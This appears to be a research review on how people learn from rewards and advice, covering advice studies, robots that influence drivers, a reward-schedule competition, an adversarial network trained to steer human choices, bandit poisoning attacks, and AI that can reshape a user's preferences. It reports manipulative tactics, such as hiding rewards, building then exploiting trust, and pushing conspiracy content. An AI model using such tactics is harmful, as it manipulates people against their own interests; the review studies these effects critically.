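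The shifting weights in the last group are weak evidence of changing values. Someone who answers inconsistently will get different fitted weights in each session even if their views stay the same. The measure of shift also adds up the changes from one session to the next, so it can only grow.

A better test would compare cases repeated within a session with cases repeated across sessions. If someone randomly departs from their usual answer 10% of the time, two of their answers to the same case will differ 18% of the time, whether they are minutes or days apart. A real change of view would make answers from different sessions differ more often. The study's design allows this comparison, but its measure of stability combines the two kinds of repeat.

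Instability also makes people harder to predict. Neural networks trained on each person's own answers had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the group unstable on both measures than for the group stable on both. In three of four tests, errors for the unstable group also increased with the number of questions since training.

How to use old answers depends on why they differ from new ones. Suppose someone chooses patient A in the first six of ten repeats and patient B in the last four. If the variation is noise, all ten answers count equally and A is the better guess, but if the person has changed their mind, B is the better guess. Even a steady trend can be ambiguous, because people who come to rely on fewer features may have worked out what matters to them or may be tired. Keswani and colleagues therefore recommend asking people for their reasons as well as their choices.

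## User studies of advice and assistance to people who are learning

Chan and colleagues simulated robots that could override the people they helped, but most real advisers can only make suggestions. Pandya and colleagues tested whether suggestions help when neither the person nor the adviser knows which arm is best.

### Advice on slot machines

The experimenters recruited 52 people online to play six simulated slot machines for 30 pulls per game. Each pull paid 0 to 4 points, and each machine's payout probabilities stayed fixed. Everyone played one game alone and one with each of four advisers, in an order that varied between people. The advisers were algorithms that highlighted a machine on the screen, though the experimenters introduced them as robots. On every pull, the person said which machine they wanted to play, then saw the suggestion and could keep or change their choice.

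Two of the advisers were ε-greedy algorithms, with ε set to 0.1 and 0.9, and a third was UCB. The fourth, horizon-aware UCB, shrinks UCB's bonus for ignorance as the game goes on. It suggests the machine with the highest value of

average reward + γ√(2 ln n / nᵢ)

where γ falls steadily from 1 on the first pull to 0 on the last. It therefore starts as ordinary UCB and ends as a greedy policy. On the earlier record of six lunches, ordinary UCB sends the diner back to place B. If the next lunch is the middle one of the series, γ is 0.5, and A wins by 1.22 to 1.17 because fewer lunches remain in which to use what the diner might learn at B.

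The two algorithms differ most near the end. Suppose that after 24 pulls, a person has tried one machine ten times and another three times. Ordinary UCB will suggest the less familiar machine even if its average is as much as 0.66 points lower, but horizon-aware UCB will do so only if the gap is below about 0.11 points.

People playing alone had an average regret of 23. In simulations, UCB also had a regret of 23 and horizon-aware UCB had 22, while the greedy algorithms had 36 (ε = 0.1) and 40 (ε = 0.9).

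These figures poorly predicted how useful each algorithm's advice would be. Only horizon-aware UCB helped people do better than they did without advice. Their regret was 6 points lower with it than with ordinary UCB, although the two algorithms differ by only 1 point on their own. The 0.1-greedy algorithm is 13 points worse than UCB on its own, yet people did 2 points better with its advice than with UCB's, though that difference could be due to chance.

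People advised by horizon-aware UCB also had lower regret than the algorithm alone. Pandya and colleagues suggest this is because people already had some idea of how much a good machine pays, whereas the algorithm started with none.

The 6-point gap is uncertain. Pandya and colleagues call it significant, but in the pairwise tests they report, only comparisons with the 0.9-greedy adviser showed clear differences. Results also varied widely from game to game. Among 31 participants, the same person's regret with horizon-aware UCB and with 0.1-greedy typically differed by 13 to 19 points. If other pairs of advisers vary as much, an average over 52 people has a standard error of at least 2 points, so the true gap could plausibly be about 2 to 10 points.

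### Explicit and implicit influence

Pandya and colleagues first looked at explicit influence, which is how often people switched to a suggestion as soon as they saw it. People switched only about 4% of the time with every adviser, or roughly once per game. A single switch can directly save at most 4 points, so these switches can't account for a 6-point difference.

The alternative is implicit influence, in which a suggestion changes what a person chooses later. The researchers measured it in three steps:

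1. They took each person's solo game and worked out what each algorithm would have suggested. They then counted how many pulls passed before the person chose those machines anyway. They call this the person's compatibility with the algorithm, and a lower number means a closer match.
2. In the advised games, they counted how many pulls passed before the person chose the machines the algorithm did suggest.
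3. They subtracted the second number from the first.

| Adviser | Regret alone | Pulls before people chose its machines, without advice | Pulls with advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-aware UCB | 22 | 5.4 | Under 2 |
| UCB | 23 | 5 to 6 | Slightly fewer |
| 0.1-greedy | 36 | 2 to 2.5 | About 2.5 |
| 0.9-greedy | 40 | 5 to 6 | Slightly fewer |

People advised by horizon-aware UCB moved to the machines it recommended more than three pulls sooner. The 0.1-greedy adviser had almost no effect, because it mostly suggested machines that people were about to choose anyway.

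This comparison is imperfect because an algorithm's suggestions depend on the game so far, and advised and solo games develop differently. A second analysis avoids part of this problem by using the choices people proposed before they saw each suggestion. These also differed from choices in solo games, so earlier advice must have affected them. They came closest to horizon-aware UCB's standards when that algorithm gave the advice, but this is weak evidence of their quality because the same algorithm scored them.

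The 4% figure may not apply elsewhere, because having to name a machine first could have made people reluctant to change their minds. Users of most recommender systems see suggestions before they have chosen anything. People's impressions also differed from their recorded switches. They agreed more strongly that they had followed horizon-aware UCB's advice than any other adviser's, although they rarely switched to its suggestion on the spot.

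### Which adviser suits which explorer

Pandya and colleagues plotted the entropy of each person's solo choices, a measure of how evenly they were spread over the machines, and sorted people by hand into two groups. One group of 21 people tried nearly every machine and then settled on one or two. The other 31 people kept exploring, and their entropy levelled off at 2.4 bits, about the same as if they had divided their choices evenly among five machines.

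Of the 21 people who settled, 12 got their best score with the horizon-aware UCB adviser and one or two with the 0.1-greedy adviser. Of the 31 who kept exploring, 12 got their best score with 0.1-greedy and 5 with horizon-aware UCB. People who settled also trusted the 0.1-greedy adviser less. The researchers conclude that people do better with an adviser that explores as they do.

The difference between the groups is unlikely to be due to chance. If the researchers had fixed the groups in advance, a gap as large as 12 out of 21 against 5 out of 31 would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. The argument isn't circular, because the researchers sorted people by their solo games and compared them on their advised games. But they chose the grouping after seeing the data. They also had only one solo game per person, so someone who happened to find a good machine early would look like a person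 who settles.

The supposed match between the 0.1-greedy algorithm and people who keep exploring is also loose. Their entropy curves have similar shapes over time, but once the algorithm has a stable favourite among six machines, it picks that machine 92% of the time, whereas these people spread their choices over five.

A footnote in the paper further limits the conclusion. Among people who kept exploring, those who did better with 0.1-greedy gained 13 points on average, while those who did better with horizon-aware UCB gained 19. Average regret was about the same with both, which implies a nearly even split, with roughly 18 of the 31 doing better with 0.1-greedy. People who settled reduced their regret to 16 with horizon-aware UCB. A designer who can't tell the groups apart would therefore lose nothing on average by giving everyone horizon-aware UCB.

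### Why advice might keep working

In *The Neural Basis of Following Advice*, Biele, Rieskamp and colleagues (2011) had 21 people choose repeatedly among four decks of cards after a previous player had recommended one in writing. Participants chose the recommended deck 41.5% of the time and an unrecommended deck with identical payoffs 21.5% of the time. The preference lasted throughout the experiment, although they received advice only once.

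If advice only raised people's first estimate of a deck, experience would soon correct it. With a learning rate of 0.2, ten draws remove 89% of any head start. A better explanation of the data was an "outcome bonus" b, which people add to every result from the recommended deck:

Q ← Q + α(r + b − Q)

The value estimate settles at b above the deck's true average. People still learned from their results, and by the second half of the experiment, those who had received bad advice were doing nearly as well as those who had received good advice.

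Brain scans showed a stronger response in reward-related areas when either a gain or a loss came from following the advice. Biele and colleagues conclude that following advice is rewarding in itself. If so, advice can change the reward a person gets as well as their estimate of it. Someone who keeps returning to a recommended restaurant may have learned that the food is good, or may partly enjoy having taken the recommendation.

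It is unclear whether an outcome bonus explains the slot-machine results, because those advisers recommended different machines during a game. People may also learn how much to trust an adviser. *Disentangling the contribution of individual and social learning processes* distinguishes a fixed bias towards advice from a learned value of following it, and reports evidence for both. A person who learns the value of advice should eventually ignore a bad adviser, but a fixed bias would persist.

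### A robot that shares the decision

When a robot acts alongside a person, each has to anticipate what the other will do. Bıyık, Lalitha and colleagues (2021) studied this in *Partner-Aware Algorithms in Decentralized Cooperative Bandit Teams*, using a bandit problem in which a person and a robot make burgers together. The person decides whether the patty or the cheese goes on the bun first, and at the same time the robot decides whether to put tomato or lettuce on top. Both want to find the combination customers like best, but the robot detects only half of the satisfied customers.

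A robot that runs ordinary UCB over the four possible burgers picks one as if the person will add the other ingredient it needs. In one of the researchers' simulated problems, customers like the four combinations 80%, 40%, 20% and 60% of the time. Suppose these are, in order, patty with lettuce, patty with tomato, cheese with lettuce and cheese with tomato. If the person chooses the first and the robot chooses the last to learn more about it, the person adds a patty and the robot adds tomato, which makes a burger neither chose. The robot still has little data on cheese with tomato, so it tries for that burger again, and the pair can keep making patty with tomato.

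The partner-aware robot instead predicts the person's next choice from their recent choices, and applies UCB only to the burgers that the predicted choice allows. Fifty-eight people tested it, making 20 burgers with each robot.

Because of the pandemic, only the first five participants worked with a physical robot, and the rest used an online version. Average regret was 2.7 with the partner-aware robot and 3.6 with ordinary UCB. The partner-aware robot also led to more satisfied customers, 13.5 out of 20 compared with 12.7, and participants said they could make the burger they wanted more often with it.

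This robot's model of the person is simpler than a bandit learner. In the experiment, it used only the person's last two choices and did not represent what they had learned from customers. Even so, adapting to the person's choices worked better than assuming that they would cooperate.

### A robot arm that teaches its operator

In *Towards Modeling and Influencing the Dynamics of Human Learning* (2023), Tian, Tomizuka and colleagues built a robot that plans using a detailed model of how people learn. Participants guided a robot arm to four points on a table by moving a finger in front of a webcam. Software made the arm drift in one direction, as if a motor were faulty, and participants had to learn to compensate. The arm's movement was an equal blend of the participant's command and the robot's guidance.

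The model represents an operator's understanding of the arm as a few numbers, such as how strongly the arm responds and how far it drifts. A neural network predicts how these numbers change after each movement. The team trained the network on data from 12 people practising without help, assuming that each person steered almost optimally given their current understanding. The robot then chose guidance to correct the operator's understanding while changing their commands as little as possible.

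Ten other people tried the arm with and without this teaching, for three one-minute runs each. The teaching robot began by exaggerating the drift, which made the fault easier to notice. Across the runs, operators' own commands were closer to optimal with teaching than without it (p = 0.001). However, they did not feel that they controlled or understood the arm better.

The only alternative to teaching that the study tested was no intervention, so it can't show how much of the benefit came from the learning model. A robot that exaggerated the fault for everyone might have done as well. The researchers also measured people's commands while the robot was still intervening, not afterwards.

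This model of a person is richer than a bandit. The operator learns how a machine behaves rather than only how rewarding each option is. They also get evidence from every movement, and their actions change the situation they face next. Tian and colleagues learned the update rule from data, whereas Chan and colleagues had to assume one. However, the model needs new data for each task, and it describes an average learner, who may differ from the person using the robot.

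The team studied changing preferences only in simulation. In one example, a robot steered a simulated operator towards a different tray because it knew the operator's first choice was full. The researchers acknowledge that the operator could also be described as having a fixed goal and finding a better way to reach it. The experiment with real people was about the physics of the arm, so it is not evidence that a robot can help people discover their tastes.

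### Practising with help and performing without it

Help can improve results while it lasts and still leave a person less able to manage alone. Srivastava, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Proximal State Nudging*, therefore judged assistance by how well people drove afterwards without it. Their system looks for situations in which help makes the largest difference:

learnability of a situation = expected reward with help − expected reward without help

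A low value means the situation is either too easy to need help or too hard for help to matter. The system steers learners towards situations with high values, while also considering how well they are doing the task. The full method then reduces its help in those situations, so that learners can see the results of their own actions.

Sixty people practised in two driving simulators, half racing around a track and half learning to park. For each task, ten people practised alone, ten with this system, and ten with standard assistance that blends the person's controls with an expert's.

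On the racetrack, people who had practised with the new system improved their unassisted lap times about five times as much as those who had used standard assistance. People who had practised alone improved even more, but they drove less smoothly and had over twice as many collisions while practising. In the parking task, the new system had its clearest advantage when people started from an unfamiliar angle, where they gained more than seven times as much as those who had used standard assistance. Such ratios can exaggerate a difference when the gain from standard assistance is small.

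The method doesn't require a model of exactly how a person learns, so it is easier to use than the robot arm's method. It does need a good measure of performance, such as the lap times available to a racing coach. A robot helping someone find food they like has no similar measure unless the person reports how much they enjoyed each meal.

### When people learn about the robot

People also learn what to expect from a robot, so it can lose its influence over them. In *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues, 2025), a simulated autonomous car was designed to make other drivers slow down or give way. It chose its moves without accounting for earlier encounters, as if drivers would always respond to the same move in the same way.

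The researchers tested this car with 45 people online and 10 in a driving simulator, each of whom encountered the car 36 times. Drivers often gave way at first, but over time the online participants passed the car more often and those in the simulator made more progress along the road.

Sagheb and colleagues then gave the robot a model of both the person's current strategy and a slower process that determines how that strategy changes. In one version, the slower process is the person's belief about what the robot is trying to do. A drone based on a simplified version of this approach varied how close people could come before it gave way. Over 25 crossings with each of 11 people, it spent less time backing away than a drone with a fixed model of the person. In a driving study with 20 people, a car using the fuller model still slowed drivers after 30 encounters. Adding random noise to the original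 car's movements did not have this lasting effect.

An ordinary bandit leaves out this kind of learning because a slot machine doesn't change its payouts to influence the player. The learner's update can still have a familiar form, however. *Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)* (Mun, Golchoubian and colleagues, 2026) uses a moving average to model a driver's belief about whether an autonomous car will give way. The average has the same form as the delta rule, with the car's latest action in place of the reward.

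Thirty participants each experienced 20 merges with three versions of the car in a simulator. One was predictable and accommodating, another was deliberately unpredictable, and a third switched between the two according to its recent success and the driver's estimated belief. Drivers increasingly took advantage of the predictable car. The switching car limited this about as well as the unpredictable one, but made people less comfortable than the predictable car did. On a seven-point scale, median trust was 5 for the predictable car, 3 for the switching car and 2 for the unpredictable car.

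In these driving studies, Sagheb and colleagues define influence as behaviour that changes what a person does and increases the robot's reward, whether or not the person benefits. The robot in an assistive bandit has no reward of its own, but it could lose a person's trust in the same way if its suggestions became hard to understand.

### Judging a suggestion by later choices

Suppose someone eats out once a week, and a restaurant they haven't tried is one star better than their usual place. If they accept a suggestion to try it once and then go back to their usual place, they gain one star. If they decline but the suggestion leads them to switch to the new restaurant three weeks sooner, they gain three stars. A system that counts only accepted suggestions would record the one-time visit as a success and the earlier switch as a failure.

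*More Isn't Always Better* (2026) describes the "switch fraction", the share of cases in which people change their answer to match an AI's, as a widely used measure of reliance on advice. By that measure, all four slot-machine advisers were almost equally ineffective. Counting how soon people chose the suggested machines would also mislead, because it would make horizon-aware UCB and 0.1-greedy look similar even though only horizon-aware UCB changed what people did.

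A better test is to randomly withhold suggestions from some people and compare the two groups' choices over the following weeks. A final period without suggestions would show whether people had learned something or had only been following the suggestions. The test should also measure how much people enjoy what they choose, because a lasting change in behaviour can leave them worse off. For example, the drivers who kept giving way to the autonomous car had changed their later choices and made less progress as a result.

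## Experiments that steer choices by controlling rewards

Pandya and colleagues' advisers could recommend a slot machine but not change its payouts, whereas people who run games or loyalty schemes can often control the rewards. In the Choice Engineering Competition, research teams tried to draw people towards one of two options purely by choosing when each would give rewards. Both options had the same total number of rewards.

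*From choice architecture to choice engineering* (Dan and Loewenstein, 2019) announced the competition and set its rules. A participant makes 100 choices between two options, and after each choice learns only whether the chosen option gave a reward. Each team must assign exactly 25 rewards to each option, and on any trial it can put a reward on both options, one or neither. A team's score is the bias it produces, measured as the percentage of choices that go to a target option named in advance, where 50% means no influence.

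Participants have no good reason to prefer the target. Always picking the same option earns 25 rewards, whichever option it is, and picking at random earns 25 on average.

Steering is possible because people in a bandit problem never see what reward the other option would have given. Suppose a person follows the delta rule with a learning rate of 0.2, starts both options at zero, and chooses by the softmax rule with β = 5. If A gives a reward the first three times they choose it, its estimate rises to 0.49, and they now choose A 92% of the time. A reward then placed on B counts towards B's 25 rewards, but the person has only an 8% chance of receiving it. Even if A gives no reward the next three times they choose it, they will still choose it 78% of the time after that. This method would fail if the screen also showed the rewards they had missed.

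### Designing a schedule from a model or from a principle

Dan and Loewenstein distinguish between choice architects, who use qualitative psychological principles, and choice engineers, who calculate a reward schedule from a quantitative model of learning. An architect who knows that first impressions matter might put all the target's rewards at the start and all the other option's rewards at the end. But the architect cannot tell from this principle how much first impressions matter or how quickly they fade. An engineer can test many schedules on simulated people who follow a particular model and keep the one that produces the largest bias toward the target. About 6 × 10⁴⁶ fixed schedules satisfy the rules, so even a computer can try only a tiny fraction of them.

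Dan and Loewenstein illustrated the difference with a simulated Q-learner, which in this task follows the delta rule. They also designed reward schedules for a different model, CATIE (Contingent Average, Trend, Inertia and Exploration). In this model, a person sometimes explores, sometimes repeats their last choice, and sometimes follows a recent trend in rewards. At other times, they consider the rewards an option has given after a similar run of events.

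| Schedule tried on the simulated delta-rule learner | Fixed in advance | Adjusted after each choice |
|---|---|---|
| Designed for a delta-rule learner | 64% | 70% |
| Based on first impressions | 55% | – |
| Designed for a CATIE person | 53% | 52% |

In the simulations, an engineer does much better than the architect if the engineer's model is right, and slightly worse if it is wrong. The simulations could not show which model correctly describes people, so Dan and Loewenstein invited other researchers to compete.

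### Which entry won which track

The competition had a static track for schedules fixed in advance and a dynamic track for programs that could respond to each person's choices. The organisers tested the entries on 3,521 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online labour market, each paired with one entry. They assigned more people to the entries that were doing well, using an algorithm for finding the best arm of a bandit, with each entry treated as an arm.

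Two papers seem to disagree about which method biases choices most. *Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models* (Dan, Plonsky and Loewenstein, 2025) concludes that engineering was the most successful approach. According to *Beyond intuition* (Hebrew University, 2025), a press release about that paper, the best schedule used CATIE and significantly outperformed schedules based on Q-learning or intuition. But *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns* (Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem, 2025) reports that the largest bias came from RaCaS, an algorithm based on a psychological idea.

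The accounts are compatible because they concern different tracks. The CATIE schedule won the static track, while RaCaS won the dynamic track and outscored every static entry.

| Entry | Track | Basis | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| RaCaS, first version | Dynamic | Psychological principle | 70.4% |
| RaCaS, second version | Dynamic | Psychological principle | 69.2% |
| CATIE schedule | Static | Learning model | About 65% |
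| RaCaS team's best fixed schedule | Static | Psychological principle | About 64% |

The figure for the CATIE schedule is calculated from the gaps that Shani-Narkiss and colleagues report between their algorithm and the static winner. The last figure comes from *Behind RaCaS*, the team's account of the competition. The RaCaS team's fixed schedule gave the target its rewards early and placed many of the other option's rewards immediately after a target reward, when the team expected people to repeat their previous choice.

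The best learning model was therefore more complex than the standard delta rule. Eckstein and colleagues likewise found, when testing how well models predict choices, that people respond to trends and repeat their choices in ways the delta rule doesn't capture. CATIE includes both tendencies.

The competition gives weaker evidence that engineering beats architecture in general. In the static track, where all teams had the same information, the best psychological schedule scored within about a point of the CATIE schedule, and the difference was not significant. RaCaS's lead of about five points over the CATIE schedule does not show that architecture is better either, because only RaCaS could adjust to each person's choices. In Dan and Loewenstein's simulations, the ability to adjust added six points when the underlying model was the same.

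### Regularity as carrot and stick

RaCaS stands for Regularity as Carrot and Stick. The idea came from informal lab tests, where colleagues playing the game kept saying they thought they had worked out its logic. The team decided to give people a pattern to discover on the target option and none on the other.

The algorithm at first rewards every second choice of the target, then every third from trial 12, every fourth from trial 26, and every fifth from trial 41. Rewards then become more frequent again, at every fourth choice from trial 61 and every third from trial 81. To penalize trying the other option, the algorithm stops the pattern and resumes it only once the person has committed to the target again. After ten unrewarded choices in a row, it returns to an easier pattern to draw the person back.

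RaCaS must still place 25 rewards on the other option. It puts many of them on trials where the target also has a reward and the person is likely to choose the target. Any left over go into the final trials.

The 262 people who played against RaCaS chose the target 69.8% of the time. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues conclude that people value regularity for its own sake, and that models based only on learning from rewards may be incomplete.

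However, about three quarters of the rewards people actually found also came from the target. On average, the target gave a reward roughly 27% of the times people chose it, compared with roughly 21% for the other option. A delta-rule learner with the same experience would usually prefer the target too, without detecting any pattern. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues describe this as a vicious circle, in which people who neglect an option find fewer of its rewards and then neglect it more.

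An experimenter could separate the two explanations by hiding the other option's rewards in the same way but scrambling the timing of the target's rewards. If the bias fell, regularity would have mattered. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues did not run this comparison and acknowledge that they cannot tell whether people were drawn by predictability, a feeling of control or a dislike of risk. They suggest asking participants whether they felt in control and whether they could reproduce the pattern.

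People earned no extra money by following the pattern, collecting about 25 rewards on average, no more than they would have by choosing at random. Those who chose the target 40% to 60% of the time collected 28, and the rest collected 24.6. Some of this difference arose in the final trials, when people who were still willing to explore could find the rewards that RaCaS had left until last. Under the other entries, the same two groups collected 30.6 and 28.6.

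### A network trained to steer people

RaCaS began with an idea about what attracts people. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, instead let a machine find out how to steer them. They used the same task, with 100 choices and 25 rewards on each option, and worked in three stages:

1. They trained a recurrent neural network to predict people's choices, using records of 484 people who had played against ordinary schedules. The competition's organisers had published these data.
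2. They trained a second network, the adversary, by reinforcement learning. It decided which options would pay on each trial and earned a point whenever the simulated person chose the target.
3. They tested the adversary on 157 new people online. The first network followed each person's choices and rewards, and passed the adversary a summary of what that person had experienced so far.

The second stage required a huge number of games, so the adversary was trained on simulated people. The third stage tested whether the simulation was good enough.

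In simulation, the adversary's bias was 76.4%. With real people it was 70%, almost the same as RaCaS achieved. The two studies used separate samples, so they do not show which method is better, but they suggest that a system trained on records of human choices can do about as well as a method that people designed using a psychological idea.

Dezfouli and colleagues identified some of the adversary's tactics, which nobody had programmed, by running it against the simulated person. The adversary began by rewarding the target several times in a row. Once the person strongly preferred the target, the adversary "burned" the other option's rewards by assigning them to trials when the person was unlikely to choose that option. At the same time, it rewarded the target only now and then, saving the remaining rewards for later. If the person tried the other option, the adversary briefly rewarded the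 target more often to bring them back.

The adversary also exploited individual habits. One simulated person tended to return to the target after a single unsuccessful try at the alternative, so the adversary placed a reward on the alternative right after each such try, when the person had just switched back to the target.

Much as in Chan and colleagues' table of robots, tactics suited to one kind of learner were much less effective with another. Dezfouli and colleagues trained another adversary against simulated Q-learners and achieved a bias of 73.4%. The adversary trained for people achieved a bias of only 55.2% against Q-learners, and the one trained for Q-learners achieved only 58.1% against the network that imitated people. The last result came from the imitation network, so it does not show directly how real people would have responded.

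The same method can serve other aims. In a trust game, a person repeatedly decides how much of 20 units to hand to a partner. The amount triples, and the partner decides how much to return. Dezfouli and colleagues used the method to train one artificial partner to earn as much as possible and another to equalize the two players' total earnings. Both moved the results in the intended direction when playing against people. The selfish partner built trust with generous repayments and then cut them, while the fair one repaid more and encouraged people to hand over more.

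### The cost of steering a bandit learner

These experiments fixed the number of rewards and measured how far people's choices moved. Related theoretical work instead examines how much someone must interfere to make a bandit algorithm choose a particular arm almost all the time, even if that arm is not the best.

In *Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (Jun, Ma and colleagues, 2018), an attacker sees each choice and its true reward, and can lower the reward before the learner receives it. Jun and colleagues proved that an attacker who does not know the arms' true averages can still steer two standard algorithms, UCB and ε-greedy with shrinking exploration, to an arm of the attacker's choice. The total amount the attacker must subtract grows only logarithmically with time.

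The attacker needs to change few rewards because a good learner soon stops trying arms that look bad. The attacker lowers the rewards of every arm except the target, and so acts only when the learner tries one of those arms. Suppose the target averages 0.5 and a better arm averages 0.8. The attacker subtracts 0.7 from every reward on the better arm, which then seems to average 0.1. By the UCB formula given earlier, the learner will try that arm about 50 times in the first 1,000 rounds and about 170 times in the first million. The total subtracted therefore grows only about three and a half times as the number of rounds grows a thousandfold. If the attacker raised the target's rewards instead, it would have to change the reward in almost every round.

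Rangi, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Saving Stochastic Bandits from Poisoning Attacks via Limited Data Verification*, extended the result to every algorithm whose regret grows logarithmically, for rewards between 0 and 1. Their attacker replaces each reward from a non-target arm with zero. They also proved that steering UCB in this setting requires a total change to the rewards that grows at least logarithmically, because UCB occasionally tries every arm whatever rewards it receives.

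When there is no limit on rewards, the attacker can subtract any amount, so a few large reductions can replace many small ones. *Near Optimal Adversarial Attack on UCB Bandits* (2020) presents an attack in which the total reduction in rewards grows only as the square root of the logarithm of the number of rounds, and proves that this is close to the lowest possible.

The theorems are about algorithms, and their assumptions are more realistic for some human choices than for others. They assume that an attacker sees and controls every reward. This is realistic for points or money paid by software, and it was true in the competition and in Dezfouli and colleagues' experiment. It is much less realistic for meals, because a delivery company can time its discounts but can't make customers enjoy food they dislike.

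The learner must also be unaware of the attack. Participants did not know that an algorithm was trying to steer them, and had only 100 choices in which to become suspicious. Over longer periods people may notice the manipulation, as drivers did with the autonomous car that tried to make them give way.

The assumption that exploration fades is the most doubtful. Someone who explores at a constant rate keeps returning to the other arm, and the attacker has to lower its reward each time. An ε-greedy learner with two arms and a constant ε of 0.1 chooses the worse-looking arm on 5% of rounds. That is 50 times in 1,000 rounds, the same as the UCB learner in the example, but 50,000 times in a million. People who forget old results, or expect the arms to change, will also keep trying the other arm. The total change to rewards needed to steer them should grow in proportion to time.

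Steering some people may take less interference than the theorems suggest. A greedy learner can abandon an arm permanently after one bad result, so an attacker may need to interfere only once. Supermarket shoppers who become less likely to explore with each repeat purchase would also need less and less interference. The logarithmic result therefore applies to a particular kind of good learner and is neither an upper nor a lower limit for people.

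Rangi and colleagues also studied a defence in which the learner sometimes checks a reward that the attacker cannot alter. A logarithmic number of checks is enough to restore good performance. A diner makes such a check by tasting their food, but someone collecting points on a screen can't, because the points are whatever the program reports.

### What successful steering proves about a model

Dan, Plonsky and Loewenstein propose comparing models of learning in a steering contest, by how much each model can bias the choices of new people. This allows researchers to compare models of any complexity. Researchers usually compare models by how well they predict choices people have already made, which requires deciding how much to penalise complicated models for their flexibility.

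Steering also tests whether a model can predict how people react to experiences unlike those in its training data, because a schedule designed to exploit the model produces sequences of rewards that would rarely occur by chance. A model that only summarises past behaviour may predict these reactions poorly.

However, a large bias does not show that a model is correct. RaCaS produced the largest bias in the competition without using a quantitative model. Rewarding the target early and hiding the other option's rewards should work on many kinds of learner, so designers with different theories can arrive at similar schedules. The score also depends on how well each team searched for a schedule, so a team with a cruder model could beat one with a more accurate model by searching better.

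Dezfouli and colleagues' network predicted a bias of 26.4 points above chance, and people showed 20. The model therefore captured much of what mattered for steering choices, but people were harder to steer than it predicted. The researchers suggest that the people who provided the training data may have differed from those in the test. They also warn that a network's predictions can be poor in situations it has not been trained on, and that an adversary will tend to create such situations if the predictions favour it. Retraining the network on the new games would help distinguish these explanations.

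In the 2019 simulations, schedules designed for CATIE moved the delta-rule learner only to 52% or 53%, whereas the CATIE schedule in the competition moved people to about 65%. If that schedule resembled the simulated ones, people cannot be learning as the simulated delta-rule learner did. This result counts against the delta rule more strongly than CATIE's victory supports CATIE.

People also vary around the average bias. For RaCaS, the reported effect size implies a standard deviation of about 17 percentage points. If the scores roughly followed a bell curve, about one person in eight would have shown no preference for the target or preferred the other option. In *Attractor Inversion*, George, Iyer and colleagues used small, interpretable networks to study adversarial reward schedules and classed 36% of people as resistant. They report that people's prior behaviour predicts their susceptibility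 (r = −0.60), and propose monitoring behavioural records for signs of steering.

That prediction should be treated with caution. George and colleagues report a slope of −0.86, but if they measured susceptibility as the change from a person's starting point, the slope would be −1 even if the starting point had nothing to do with where the person ended up, because people who start low have further to rise. Monitoring is also difficult because a customer's behaviour can change when a restaurant improves or the customer's tastes change. An auditor would need to know what rewards the customer received as well as what they chose.

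### Steered choices and lasting tastes

Participants in both studies had little money at stake. They received $0.40 for taking part and one cent for each reward. In the RaCaS group, the difference in earnings between people who divided their choices fairly evenly and everyone else was 3.4 cents. Someone choosing a pension or a medical treatment would have a much stronger reason to check the alternative, though many such choices offer fewer chances to learn.

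The sessions were also short. RaCaS saved the other option's leftover rewards for the final trials, where some people found them. In a longer session with the same rules, a designer would have more time to build a preference but also more rewards to hide. Neither study shows whether the bias would persist after 1,000 choices or a week's break.

Shani-Narkiss and colleagues compare their result with research on nudges, small changes in how a choice is presented. They cite a meta-analysis that put the average effect of nudges at 0.04 standard deviations after correcting for publication bias, compared with 1.16 for RaCaS. But a nudge such as a default does not change the options' outcomes, while RaCaS controlled the outcome of every choice. The comparison is evidence that controlling outcomes is powerful, but it gives little reason to think that subtle changes in presentation work better than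 the meta-analysis found.

Most importantly for a model of preferences, the experiments changed choices without showing any change in taste. A cent is worth the same whichever button produces it, so people presumably chose the target because they expected it to pay more often or enjoyed following its pattern. No one tested whether they still preferred it after the steering stopped. Such effects may fade. *Rooted in Choice*, a researcher's account of work on people's unexplained preferences between seemingly identical options, reports that one session of feedback shifted these preferences, but the original ones had returned a month later.

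A better test would use things people can enjoy, such as songs or comics. An experimenter could offer two kinds of equal overall quality and control when the best examples of each appeared. Participants would then choose freely from new examples of equal quality and rate each one. If steering had changed only their value estimates, their preference for the favoured kind should fade as they tried more of both. If it had changed their tastes, they would also rate that kind higher.

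Even a temporary bias can mislead a system that learns from choices. After RaCaS, a recommender built to assume noisy optimality would infer a clear preference for one of two options that held the same number of rewards. A company could create such a bias without intending to. If a music service controls which songs represent each genre and trains its software to increase plays of one genre, the software could learn to offer that genre's best songs early and the other's best songs when the listener is unlikely to play them. The listener's history would then look like evidence that the service had understood their taste.

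## Which influence a robot should aim for when tastes can change

When tastes are fixed, a designer can judge a robot's influence by whether it lowers regret. The average rewards do not depend on the robot, so one restaurant is better for a diner even if nobody knows which. A suggestion that leads the diner there sooner helps them, though they may still object if the robot tricked them.

Minimizing regret fails as a standard once the robot can change the rewards. Suppose a diner always eats at place A, which is worth 0.6 to them, although place B is worth 0.8. Their regret is 0.2 per lunch. A robot could take the diner to B, help them acquire a taste for A until it is also worth 0.8, or put them off B until it is worth only 0.6. All three bring regret to zero, but putting the diner off B doesn't improve their lunches and takes away a better option.

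The ratings of comics and songs suggest that exposure can change enjoyment, at least briefly, so a designer can't assume that tastes are fixed.

### A decision process in which rewards change

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give this problem a formal description. They start from the Markov decision process, a standard model in which each action earns a reward and affects the situation that follows. In their version, the dynamic-reward Markov decision process, an action can also affect how the person judges outcomes. It has five parts:

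- a set S of situations
- a set Θ of cognitive states the person could be in
- a set A of actions the AI system could take
- a transition rule T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), which gives the probability of each next situation and next cognitive state
- a reward function R_θ(s, a, s′) for each cognitive state θ

A person in one cognitive state can have views about what should happen to them when they are in another. In the main example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. In his natural state, Bob assigns a reward of 10 to the system doing nothing and −100 to it showing him conspiracy theories. Seeing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who assigns −100 to the system doing nothing and 100 to it showing him more. If the system stops showing them, he returns to his natural state.

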